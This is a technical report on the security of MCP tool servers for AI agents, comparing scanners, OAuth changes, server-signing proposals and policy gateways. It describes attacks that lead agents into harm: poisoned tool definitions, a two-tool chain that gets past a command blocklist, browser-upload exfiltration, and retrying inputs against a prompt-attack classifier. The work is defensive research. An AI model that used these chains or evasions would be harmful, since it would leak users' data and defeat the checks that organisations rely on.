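Pattern rules and model judges both need the tool definitions, and getting them can be risky because a scanner has to start a local server to get its list of tools. Snyk warns that scanning a configuration runs the commands in it. The second malicious server that Koi reported ran its attack during installation, so a scan could have triggered it. Agent Scan shows each command and asks for permission before running it, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers inside a container or virtual machine. Cisco's scanner can instead read a saved list of tools, but somebody usually has to run an unfamiliar local server once to produce that list.

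### Comparing the code with the description

A scanner has to examine the code to test whether a definition is true. Cisco's scanner does this in a "behavioural" mode that covers ten programming languages. According to Cisco, conventional program analysis first follows each argument of a tool call through the server's functions and files and records where it ends up, for example in a file or a network request. A language model then compares this record with the tool's documentation and flags behaviour that the documentation does not mention.

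`postmark-mcp` had this kind of mismatch, because it was described as sending an email but its code also secretly sent a copy to a stranger. Cisco states that its scanner "would have flagged it", which is plausible, but Cisco wrote this after the attack and did not report testing the scanner on the package.

This mode needs source code, which is usually unavailable for remote servers. Without it, Cisco tells users to fall back on the pattern rules, the model judge and Cisco's online service. Strict companies that follow GitHub's advice to approve only remote servers therefore end up with the servers that a scanner can examine least.

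### VIPER-MCP: what descriptions cannot show

The sample report in Cisco's documentation marks a tool called `execute_system_command` as "Safe: No". Running commands is dangerous, but the user may have installed the tool for that purpose. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how often scanners flag intended behavior as unsafe, and built their own scanner that analyzes code.

VIPER-MCP starts with taint analysis, a standard technique that marks outside data as "tainted" and follows it through a program. Here the tainted data are the arguments of a tool call. The analysis looks for places where they reach a dangerous operation without an adequate check on the way. It covers three types of flaw:

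- **Command injection:** an argument becomes part of a command that the server's computer runs.
- **Path traversal:** a file name leads outside the folder that the tool is supposed to use.
- **Server-side request forgery:** an argument makes the server contact an address of the attacker's choosing, such as a machine inside a company's network.

An attacker may not be able to exploit a dangerous path in the code, because the attacker only controls text that an agent reads, and the agent may pick another tool or change a strange-looking argument before sending it. VIPER-MCP therefore tries the attack on a test copy of the server. A language model writes a request, an agent acts on it, and monitoring code inside the server records whether the attacker's value reached the dangerous operation. The system rewords the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, or adjusts the value if the agent chose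 the right tool but altered the value, and then tries again.

The researchers ran this on 39,884 repositories and demonstrated 106 previously unknown flaws. When they wrote, 67 of these had numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One flaw was in bytebot, an agent for operating a desktop computer, with about 11,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks). Its file-writing tool put the file's path into a system command without checking it, so an attacker could run commands with full privileges inside the program's container, and nothing in the tool's description indicated this.

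Sun and colleagues then compared VIPER-MCP with Cisco's scanner and MCPSafetyScanner, a research tool that uses AI agents to probe a running server. They used 130 servers with known flaws and 130 in which two security experts had found none of the three types of flaw.

| Scanner | Clean servers flagged | False-positive rate | Flawed servers missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 of 130 | 43.1% | 83 of 130 | 63.8% |
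| Cisco's scanner | 32 of 130 | 24.6% | 95 of 130 | 73.1% |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 of 130 | 0% | 10 of 130 | 7.7% |

Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the flawed servers and 32 of the clean ones, so for these types of flaw, a warning was almost as likely on a clean server as on a flawed one. MCPSafetyScanner flagged clean servers more often than flawed ones, although the researchers had to convert its written reports into yes-or-no verdicts.

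Sun and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with its model judge switched on, and they attribute both of its error rates to the judge's reliance on tool descriptions. The judge raised false alarms because a legitimate tool that can delete files or run commands looks unsafe from its description. It missed real flaws because they were in how the code handled arguments, which a description does not show.

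The comparison favors VIPER-MCP because it had discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers itself and was almost certain to find them again. The researchers attribute its ten misses to types of flaw it does not cover, which puts them among the other 63 servers. Its miss rate on those 63 is about 16%, still far below Cisco's overall miss rate.

The test is also a little unfair to Cisco, because the company built its scanner mainly to detect malicious tools and none of the 130 flawed servers was included for being malicious. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been intended. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, lists over-privileged tools among the scanner's targets, and a company may well want to know about a tool that can run any command. But a buyer who reads "Safe: No" cannot tell whether the tool is powerful, flawed or malicious.

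### Two harmless tools, one dangerous pair

VIPER-MCP confirms a flaw by getting an agent to use one vulnerable tool. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in a row.

The main example is a server with two tools. One runs system commands but blocks any that contain forbidden words, such as the command for deleting files. The other writes text to a file. Each seems reasonable alone, but an attacker can have the agent write a forbidden command to a file and then run the file. The command tool checks only the request it receives, and the request to run the file doesn't contain the forbidden word.

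Ordinary code analysis misses this because it relies on a call graph, a map of which functions in a program call which others. Neither tool here calls the other. The language model selects one after the other at run time, and the data passes between them through a file on disk, so even a call graph built from the complete source code would show no connection between the two tools.

The researchers' system, SCAN-MCP, reconstructs these missing connections. It first matches each tool to the code behind it and lists where the tool takes in data and what it can affect. A language model then assesses whether the first tool in every ordered pair on the server (72 pairs for nine tools) could feed data to the second or enable it. Fixed rules keep only chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in an operation that could do damage. The model then drafts a demonstration of each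 suspected flaw that a person can test.

Across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) concerned chains. To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tested all 150 reports about them by hand in isolated virtual machines. They confirmed 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 reports about chains. When they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, from the same starting conditions, none of the harmful effects occurred.

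One confirmed chain involved a widely used server for controlling a web browser. An agent could open an attacker's website, click its upload button and upload a private file from the user's machine. Opening pages, clicking and uploading are all normal browser actions. The vendor first told the researchers the problem was outside its security scope, then fixed the way the server handled upload paths about two weeks later.

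The 83% does not mean that the full set of servers has some 22,000 real flaws. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of those in the sample, so nobody has checked how accurate SCAN-MCP is on chains in large servers. Several reports can also describe the same mistake.

Zha and colleagues ran four other methods on the same 100 servers and applied the same test to every report:

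| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep (rules applied to code) | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (language model) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's scanner, behavioural mode | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Cisco's scanner did poorly in this study, but in a different way than in Sun and colleagues' test. It raised many false alarms when working from descriptions, but when working from code it raised only two alarms on 100 servers, both false, and found none of the flaws that the other methods confirmed. In this mode, it checked whether each tool's code matched its description. The study assumed that the servers were honest, and an honest server with a bug usually does what its description promises, so the result does not show how well the mode detects deception. It is evidence against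 Cisco's statement that the mode also catches unsafe handling of user input.

SCAN-MCP misses flaws too. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP did not report. When the researchers switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, confirmed findings rose from 124 to 168, but total reports rose from 150 to 519, and most of the extra reports were wrong. SCAN-MCP's recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in those 100 servers.

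SCAN-MCP also considers only chains within one server, while the WhatsApp attack ran across two. Invariant Labs had addressed chains across servers in July 2025 with "toxic flow analysis", a feature of MCP-Scan. It maps the tools from every server on a user's machine and warns if together they provide exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to send data out, the combination behind the GitHub leak. The warning can appear even if none of the tools has a flaw, so many useful assistants will trigger it, and the only complete remedy is to remove or restrict a tool.

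### From 17,558 reports to 93 flaws

Trend Micro, a security company, tried a simpler approach and had AI agents review code. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a scan of just over 19,000 open-source repositories in which most of the reported flaws were false positives.

An agent based on Google's Gemini model first reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. The researchers checked a few and found that it was flagging every possible issue, despite instructions not to. They asked the same model to review its own reports critically, and it kept just over 15,000. They then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to a second agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. People reviewed those 438 and confirmed 93.

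About 4% of the sampled reports led to a confirmed flaw. Of the reports that passed all three rounds of AI review, only 21% were right. The most common reason for rejection, in 56% of the 438 cases, was that the agent had ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could use a database tool to change data when the server already allowed users to do so. In other cases, exploiting the flaw required direct access to a local server, and an attacker with that access would already have a better way to attack.

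SQL injection was the most common type of confirmed flaw (26%), followed by flaws that let an attacker run code (22.5%) and path traversal (19%).

Oliveira and Fiser estimate from this that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories are exploitable, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But the 4% is a share of reports, and they multiply it by the number of repositories. Multiplying it by the roughly 15,000 reports gives about 610 flaws, in fewer repositories than that because some had more than one. The true total could still be higher, since the second agent discarded 1,849 sampled reports that no person reviewed, and the first agent may have missed flaws.

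These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But SCAN-MCP's higher accuracy came partly from the analysis surrounding its model. When Zha and colleagues gave the same model only the raw code, the share of correct reports fell from 83% to 51%.

### What researchers count as a flaw

Part of the gap between these studies comes from different definitions. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran code-analysis tools on 222 popular servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 86% of them. Of their 15,962 findings, 46% were missing authorisation or authentication, meaning the server did not check what a caller may do or who the caller is. Oliveira and Fiser did not count these missing checks because most MCP servers lack them. A vendor could cite a study for either 86% or 4%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first is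 a share of servers and the second is a share of reports.

The researchers also disagree about whether a tool that can run any command is a vulnerability. Sun and colleagues do not count it as one if running any command is the tool's purpose. Zha and colleagues report a serious flaw in a server whose command tool runs whatever it receives. Both positions make sense. The tool works as designed, so its author has no bug to fix, but an agent that reads strangers' emails probably shouldn't have it. Whether such a tool is acceptable depends on what else the agent can reach, and a scanner that examines one server at a time lacks that information.

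### What a clean scan is worth

The published error rates support much less confidence in scanning than Cisco promises, at least for flawed servers. Cisco says scanning gives security teams "the confidence to proceed with new AI innovations without compromising security".

Suppose a company considers 1,000 servers, 50 of which have a flaw of the types in Sun and colleagues' test. At the error rates they measured, Cisco's description-based scan would pass about 753 servers, 37 of them flawed. The share of flawed servers would fall only from 5% to 4.9%, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that a server lacks these flaws. VIPER-MCP, at the higher miss rate of 16%, would pass 958 servers, about eight of them (0.8%) flawed. It takes about 15 minutes per server, which is easily practical for a company with a few dozen servers.

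None of these calculations apply to malicious servers. A study of those would need servers built or altered to do harm, such as the ones in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, which ran Cisco's pattern rules on tool lists from malicious sessions. A clean scan of the definitions gives some reassurance against crude tool poisoning, because hostile instructions have to appear in the text to affect the agent. But it would miss an attack like `postmark-mcp`, where the definitions were harmless. A scan of the code could catch such an attack, but only in the version scanned.

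The label "clean" can also mean less than it seems to. Kumar and colleagues set Cisco's scanner to examine at most five files per repository. MCP-Scan shows any tool on its list of exceptions in green, even if it finds problems with that tool. The server in the Deadbugz campaign turned hostile only after a client's third tool call, so a scanner that connected once would have received harmless definitions.

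A buyer who receives a clean report should therefore ask which version the scanner examined, whether it examined the code or only the definitions, and how much of the code it covered. If it examined only the definitions, the buyer can reasonably believe that it detected no hostile text in them that day, but still does not know whether the code is sound or does what the definitions say.

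## The July 2026 MCP specification and proposals to sign servers

A scan applies to one version of a server, so a client needs some way to tell whether it is still dealing with that version. The label "verified" rarely settles this, because it can answer any of three separate questions:

- Is this the server that the client meant to reach?
- May this client call it?
- Are its code and tool definitions the ones that somebody reviewed?

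For a remote server, TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, confirms that the client reached the address it asked for. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that an attacker can hold a valid certificate for their own domain, so TLS does not show that the address deserves trust. OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without the password, covers whether the client has permission to call the server.

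The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP made the protocol's OAuth rules much stricter. Its full list of changes, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), includes no feature for signing servers or proving what code they run. Two outside proposals try to fill part of that gap.

### From no login to OAuth

The first version of MCP was mainly for local tools and set no authentication requirements for remote servers. The March 2025 version added OAuth, in which the user signs in at an authorization server that may belong to the MCP server's operator or to a separate login provider. The authorization server issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to every request and the MCP server checks. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the changes up to 2025, and the MCP project's release notes cover those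 made in July 2026.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirements |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with automatic registration of clients recommended |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one MCP server, which must check that a token is meant for it |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred over automatic registration |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server answered them; automatic registration deprecated |

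Registration lets an authorization server identify which program is asking for access. With automatic registration (Dynamic Client Registration), an unknown client registers itself and the authorization server stores a record of it. With a client metadata document, the client's ID is a web address where the authorization server reads a description of the client. This allows a client and an authorization server with no prior contact to work together without storing anything in advance.

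A metadata document identifies a client but does not always prove that the caller is that client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that these documents alone cannot stop impersonation when the login response goes to a program on the user's own machine.

### One login, step by step

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant that a user has asked to fetch a board presentation from the company's file store. The file store is a remote MCP server that the assistant has never contacted before. Under the July rules, the login runs as follows:

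1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store refuses and replies with the address of a file that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The assistant picks one, downloads its description and records its exact name, called the issuer.
3. The assistant creates a random secret and opens the authorization server's login page in the user's browser. The request includes a hash of the secret and a `resource` parameter that names the file store.
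4. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code and, ideally, its own name.
5. The assistant compares that name with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code and the secret to the authorization server and receives an access token.
6. The assistant repeats its original request with the token. The file store checks that the token was issued for it and returns the presentation.

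Someone who intercepts the one-time code cannot exchange it for a token without the random secret, which the assistant has not yet revealed.

The `resource` parameter provides **audience binding**, which stops one server from using a token it receives to access another. Suppose the assistant also connects to a malicious server that uses the same company login. Without binding, that server could present its token to the file store, which could accept it as a valid token from a trusted authorization server. Binding makes the token name the malicious server as its audience, so the file store must reject it. This works only if the authorization server supports binding and the file store checks the audience.

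**Issuer validation** stops a hostile authorization server from collecting codes that an honest one issued. In this attack, called a mix-up, the assistant treats the attacker's server as the one handling the login, but the user approves access at the honest server. Without issuer validation, the assistant sends the resulting code to the attacker along with the random secret, so the secret gives no protection. With it, the assistant finds the honest server's name where it expected the attacker's and stops before sending anything.

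Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains why this matters more for MCP than for most software. OAuth was developed around thousands of apps sharing one authorization server, while a single MCP host may connect to many MCP servers, each with its own authorization server. The more authorization servers a client uses, the more likely it is that one is hostile. For the same reason, the July revision forbids clients to reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

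The issuer check can still fail if an authorization server leaves its name out of the response. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), servers "SHOULD" include the name, but don't have to. If it is missing and the recorded server never advertised that it would send one, the client continues. In a mix-up attack, the recorded server belongs to the attacker, who won't advertise this, so the protection depends on the honest server including its name. The project expects to require the name in a later revision.

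A flawless login also doesn't show what the agent will do next. Dissanayaka notes that after the user approves once, the agent may make hundreds of calls that the user never pictured. OAuth can limit the damage through scopes, which restrict a token to certain actions. The client is supposed to start with few scopes, and if a call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scope so that the client can request it. A token limited to a single repository would have prevented the GitHub leak. Scopes would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which misused the permission to send mail that it needed to function.

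### Servers that ask for no login

Authorization was "OPTIONAL" in the March 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol and still is in the July 2026 text, although Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025. A remote server that accepts anyone therefore complies with the protocol. Local servers are not supposed to use the protocol's authorization and instead take their credentials from settings on the user's machine.

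*MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026), published on 2 December, has the newest count. Of 8,774 hosted servers, 4,664 (53%) returned their full list of tools to a request without credentials. Another 34% enforced OAuth, and 6% used API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. Aleinikov used a 30 November snapshot shared by AllMCPs, a directory that tests the servers it lists.

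AllMCPs requested the list of tools but did not call any of them. A server can show its list to everyone and still require a token to run a tool, so the share that accepts unauthenticated calls may be lower than 53%.

Zhou and colleagues reported a lower figure in May 2026. They searched for servers with two search engines for internet-connected machines, confirmed that 7,973 were live, and found that 3,233 of those (about 41%) exposed their tools without authentication. The gap between 41% and 53% does not show that exposure got worse, because the 41% came from internet scans and the 53% from a directory. Neither sample covers all servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services in late April, four days after the company began scanning for them, and had more than 21,000 in its data by 6 May.

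Some servers can reasonably be left open. One that searches public documentation, for example, has little reason to require a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one was a company's internal customer system that had accidentally gone online without authentication. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

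*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of the 414 servers it audited lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers protected by API keys or fixed tokens, though many of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess. The more worrying result is that a pool of 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running system commands without requiring any credentials. Judging by the tools' names and descriptions, anyone on the internet could run commands on those machines.

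Servers that do use OAuth often implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, for a total of 325. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers.

The sample leans towards weaker servers, though. The researchers tested only servers that offered automatic registration, and they had to exclude 316 because strict company access controls blocked testing. They also published before the July revision, which deprecates automatic registration but lets existing servers keep it for at least a year.

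### What a signature adds to a hash

Invariant Labs' scanner compares hashes of tool definitions to detect changes from what the client saw before. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes the same kind of hash. A hash alone cannot show who made a change or whether the first version came from the right publisher.

A digital signature also identifies the document's publisher, using a pair of keys as the official registry's domain check does. The publisher's software computes a hash of the document and uses the private key to create a signature from that hash. The client computes the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if the document has changed or if someone signed it with a different key.

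Both sides have to hash exactly the same bytes. JavaScript writes 1.0 as `1` and Python writes it as `1.0`, so a legitimate signature could fail verification because of formatting. Both proposals therefore prescribe one standard way to write out the data before hashing.

The client also needs the public key from a source it already trusts. If the server supplies its own key, a valid signature shows only that the signer held the matching private key, not who the signer is. The set of keys that a client accepts in advance is its trust root, and whoever controls this set decides which servers count as verified.

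### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Metere works for Enclawed, which makes a security-hardened platform for AI agents. The company wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool those servers might offer, including any that could delete a whole mailbox. The resulting design has the server publish a small signed file at a fixed address on its website. Here is an invented example in Metere's format:

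```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "com.example.mail",
  "publisher": "example-corp",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "internal",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mail.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-corp-2026",
  "signature": "(signature goes here)"
}
```

The `clearance` field gives the highest sensitivity level of data that the server may handle, on a scale that starts at public. A hospital or a government office can use its own scale. The host's operator keeps the trust root, which also lists the clearance levels that each key may be used to approve. The strict edition of Enclawed's software locks the trust root at start-up.

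Before the first tool call, the host downloads the file and checks that:

- a key in the trust root signed it, and that key has not expired;
- the key may vouch for the stated level;
- the signature matches the contents;
- the level is high enough for the data involved;
- the address matches, if the file lists any addresses.

The strict edition refuses the connection if any check fails, while the open edition only warns. The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and blocks calls to any other tool before anything leaves the machine. It records each decision in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

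The signed file contains no hash of the server's code or tool definitions, so an operator could replace both without changing the file, and every check would still pass. Metere acknowledges this and leaves detecting such changes to separate monitoring software. The list of permitted tools doesn't prevent a permitted tool from changing its behaviour, because the host checks only the tool's name. The signed file therefore shows that somebody the company trusts has vouched for the server, but not that the server runs reviewed code.

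Google does not publish such a file. In the deployment that prompted the design, the host does not check the server's signature. It relies instead on a connector that Enclawed itself signed and on the list of permitted tools. The list is the useful protection there, and any host could keep one without signatures.

Metere's evaluation is large but narrow. A language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged files, and the host rejected them all. Because the list accepts only exact matches and the model had no trusted private key, any correct implementation would have done the same. Metere acknowledges this, noting that the result does not depend on how capable the model is.

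A smaller set of tests written for the project was more informative. It exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which accepted a valid file from the wrong address. In a live trial against Google's Gmail server, a permitted tool was allowed and a forbidden one was blocked. No test covered a trusted server that becomes malicious.

Metere wants the MCP project to adopt the format, arguing that a signed file is of little use unless every host can read it. If each vendor invented its own format, a server would have to publish a separate file for each. The argument is reasonable, though Enclawed would also gain if its design became the standard. Metere writes that the proposal has not yet gone to MCP's maintainers, but the acknowledgements mention a companion proposal, number 2809, in the maintainers' repository. MCP's Security Interest Group sorts such proposals, and its scope includes server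 identity.

### The MCPS Internet-Draft

The draft *MCPS*, short for "MCP Secure" (Sharif, 2026), proposes signing identities, tool definitions and every message between client and server. A trust authority, which can be the company itself, issues each agent or server a "passport" that ties a public key to a web address.

A tool's author signs its name, description and input schema together. Each time the client connects, it checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it stored the first time. If the hash has changed, the client can ask the user, refuse the tool or accept the new version. The draft recommends refusal at its two strictest levels, which require signed definitions.

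This would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration, mostly because of the stored hash. The attacker owned the malicious server and could have signed the new description too. The signature helps more when an outsider alters an honest author's definition, because the outsider lacks the key. Signed messages, which the NSA's guidance also calls for, protect against tampering in transit. They would not have exposed `postmark-mcp`, because its replies did come from the server.

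MCPS no longer fits the current protocol. In Sharif's design, client and server agree to use signing during `initialize`, an opening exchange of messages that the July revision removed. The defence against an attacker who strips out the signing depends on the same exchange. The draft would need a new way to negotiate signing before it could work with that revision. Metere's design is less affected because it used `initialize` only as an optional second way to deliver the signed file.

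Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and each version is valid for at most six months. The March version of MCPS was valid until 14 September 2026 at the latest. A version numbered 01 also exists, with its own six-month limit. The IETF's page for Sharif's March version listed it as an individual draft with no stream, so it was not on any route to publication as a standard.

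Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, also has a stake in the proposal. *We submitted MCPS to the IETF*, posted under Sharif's user name, razashariff, compares MCP to unencrypted HTTP and MCPS to HTTPS. The post credits "our audit" with finding that 41% of 518 servers had no authentication, while the draft credits the same numbers to research by TapAuth. For evaluation, the draft mentions 75 software tests in one programming language and 53 in another. It reports no trial against attackers and no measure of how often honest updates would raise alarms.

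### Signed images in Docker's catalogue

Docker's catalogue distributes MCP servers as container images, which package a program with nearly everything it needs to run. Docker signs the images it builds itself. The signature covers a hash of the whole image, so unlike either outside proposal, it covers the server's code. It also covers the server's dependencies, which kept changing in Corelight's tests.

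| Scheme | What the signature covers | Would new code break it? | Would a new tool definition break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested Tool-Server Admission | The server's identity, address and clearance | No | No |
| MCPS | Tool definitions and messages | No | Yes, unless the author signs again |
| Docker's signed images | The packaged program | Yes | Only if the change needs a new image |

The Deadbugz server shows why the last entry matters. Its hostile definitions were in the code from the start, so a signature on its image would have stayed valid after the server began returning them.

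Image signing also works only for servers that people run themselves, because a client can't access a remote server's code to hash it. Metere's design works for remote servers, but for those it can confirm only who vouched for the operator.

### Good signatures on bad servers

The main objection to all these schemes is that a signature shows who published something and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is safe. The developer of `postmark-mcp` would have held the signing key and could have signed the malicious release just like the fifteen or so before it. Sharif's draft tells implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

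Signatures would have been more useful against the hijackings of `@kolbo/mcp` and Microsoft's Agent Framework package, where outsiders published under a genuine name. The false releases would have failed a signature check if the publishers had kept their signing keys away from the systems the attackers reached and if clients had required signatures. Both conditions are hard to meet. Many projects build and sign releases automatically, and an attacker who controls that process gets valid signatures too.

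Supporters of signing can reply that it lets clients enforce a reviewer's decisions. A reviewer who has read a release can sign its hash, and clients can refuse to run anything else. This would close the gap in Visual Studio Code's allowlist, which checked local servers only by name. The reviewer can also revoke the approval if they later find a problem. A client that regularly checked for revocations could have shut down the copies of `postmark-mcp` that kept running after the package was removed from npm.

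This is the best argument for signing, but the two proposals support it only partly. Metere's proposal has no revocation service yet, only expiry dates on the signers' keys. In its strict edition, removing a bad key requires restarting the host, because the trust root is locked while the host runs.

MCPS supports revocation, and clients fetch a fresh list every five minutes by default. But revocation cancels a publisher's whole passport, so there is no way to recall one bad tool and keep the rest. The draft also requires revocation only at the strictest level. At that level, a client must refuse to connect if it cannot reach the revocation service and has no recent response stored, so an outage of the service could stop an agent's work.

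The strictest level also requires the trust authority to audit a server's security before issuing a passport, but signing does not make that audit more accurate. A trust authority that relied on Cisco's scanner would have issued valid passports to most of the flawed servers in Sun and colleagues' test.

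## MCP gateways: checking each call as it passes

Scans and signatures cover a server before an agent uses it. A gateway, the proxy between agents and servers, can then block a single harmful call to a server that passed every earlier check. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. On 3 March 2026, AWS announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* that customers could attach rules to this gateway without changing their agents' code.

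### One call through the gateway

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a file in one of the company's GitHub repositories. A gateway with a full set of checks would handle the tool call as follows:

1. It checks the access token that came with the call, to establish which user and which agent are asking.
2. It compares a hash of the tool's current definition with the hash it stored when the company approved the tool.
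3. It applies the company's policy, which says whether this user may change files in this repository.
4. It searches the arguments for secrets, such as passwords, and for hostile instructions.
5. It forwards the call to the GitHub server with a separate token meant for that server.
6. It searches the result in the same way before the text reaches the model.
7. It records the call, the decision and the rule behind it.

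Microsoft recommends several of these steps in its guidance for Azure. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that the guidance calls for a gateway that rejects any call without a valid token for the right audience, and a registry that stores tool definitions and detects changes to them. Without a gateway, each server's developer would have to build such checks, which Dhamsania considers a good fit only for a single internal tool.

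The comparison in step 2 has the same limits at a gateway as in a client. A remote server can also run entirely different code from that in its public repository, as The Hacker News points out, and comparing definitions would not reveal this.

A gateway also concentrates risk. It may hold tokens for every server behind it, and its log may contain private data from call arguments. An attacker who breaks into it can therefore gain far more than from any one server.

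### Writing the rules

AWS customers write their rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or describe them in English and let software draft the Cedar version. A rule permits or forbids an action, and its conditions can refer to the user and to the arguments. The gateway applies the rules outside the agent, so hostile text that misleads the model cannot change them. Here is an invented policy for the GitHub example, in pseudocode:

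```
block every call that no rule below allows

allow read_file
    if the user is a developer

allow write_file
    if the user is a developer
    and the repository belongs to example-corp

block write_file
    if the repository is public
    and the agent has read a private repository in this session
```

AWS says Cedar resolves conflicts the same way, allowing a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The last rule here would have stopped the GitHub leak, in which an agent copied private data into a public repository.

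That rule requires a record of what the agent read earlier and information on whether the repository is public, neither of which is in the call. The company would have to keep a list of which repositories are public or look this up with its own code. AgentCore can run such code before or after each call, according to HKU SPACE's copy of the AWS blog post *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

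It is easy to make small mistakes in these rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the sample rule requires an amount below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. AWS's tools can detect rules that are too permissive or that no call could ever satisfy, but they cannot check whether a limit is the one the company intended. A trial mode, LOG_ONLY, records the rules' decisions without enforcing them, so the company has a chance to find such errors before any calls are blocked.

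The rules also have to be switched on. An AgentCore gateway with no policy engine attached lets agents call every tool behind it, according to Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway*.

### Scoring text for hostile instructions

Fixed rules can compare names and amounts but cannot recognise a hostile sentence, so gateways use classifiers for this, which are models that score how likely a text is to belong to a category. AWS added them to its AgentCore gateway in June (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

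*I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) describes classifiers for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information. Each returns a score from 0 to 1, and the customer's rule sets the score at which the gateway blocks the text. The default threshold is 0.4 for prompt attacks and 0.2 for the other two. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate calls. Each company has to measure recall and false positives for itself, and AWS advises customers to do this by running their own traffic through LOG_ONLY mode and counting the errors at several thresholds.

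In Jinno's test, the gateway blocked a violent sentence in Japanese three times out of four, probably because the score varied around the threshold. Jinno tried only a few prompts and did not test the injection classifier, but if its scores vary in the same way, an attacker could sometimes succeed just by repeating an attempt.

The gateway scores a result after the tool has run, so it can stop hostile text or private data from going any further, but it cannot recall an email the tool has already sent. It also needs the complete result, so when an agent in Jinno's trial streamed its answers piece by piece, the gateway could not evaluate them and blocked them all.

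### When a check fails or takes too long

Every gateway needs a rule for what to do when a check does not finish. A gateway that "fails open" lets the call through, so an attacker who can overload the checker can bypass the protection. A gateway that "fails closed" blocks the call, so an outage of the checker stops every agent behind it.

AgentCore failed closed in Jinno's trial. Jinno wrote one rule to cover two AI services, and the gateway then rejected every request to one of them, including harmless ones. According to the error message, the gateway could not evaluate the rule because an attribute was missing. Writing separate rules for the two services solved the problem.

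AgentCore might treat a timeout differently from a missing attribute, however. AWS's overview of the feature, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, does not explain what happens when a check times out, and neither does Dhamsania's account of Microsoft's guidance. A buyer can find out by disconnecting the checker during a trial and seeing whether calls still go through.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

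The July revision of MCP made some of a gateway's work easier and some of it harder.

MCP requests sent over HTTP now name the method and the tool in their headers, but a client could name a harmless tool in the headers and a different one in the body. According to the blog post *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, servers reject requests in which the two don't match. A gateway that reads only the headers relies on each server to catch a mismatch. A gateway that also reads the body to inspect the arguments can compare the two itself.

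**Sessions.** The revision removed the session ID that tied a client's calls together, so gateways that routed traffic by it need rewriting, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) points out. For services that still need to connect several calls, Model Context Protocol suggests that a tool issue a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an argument. This handle is a poor basis for security because a gateway would have to know which argument holds it, and a misled model could leave it out.

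**Client names.** Every request now includes the client's name and version. The client fills these in itself, so the gateway still needs the access token to establish who is calling.

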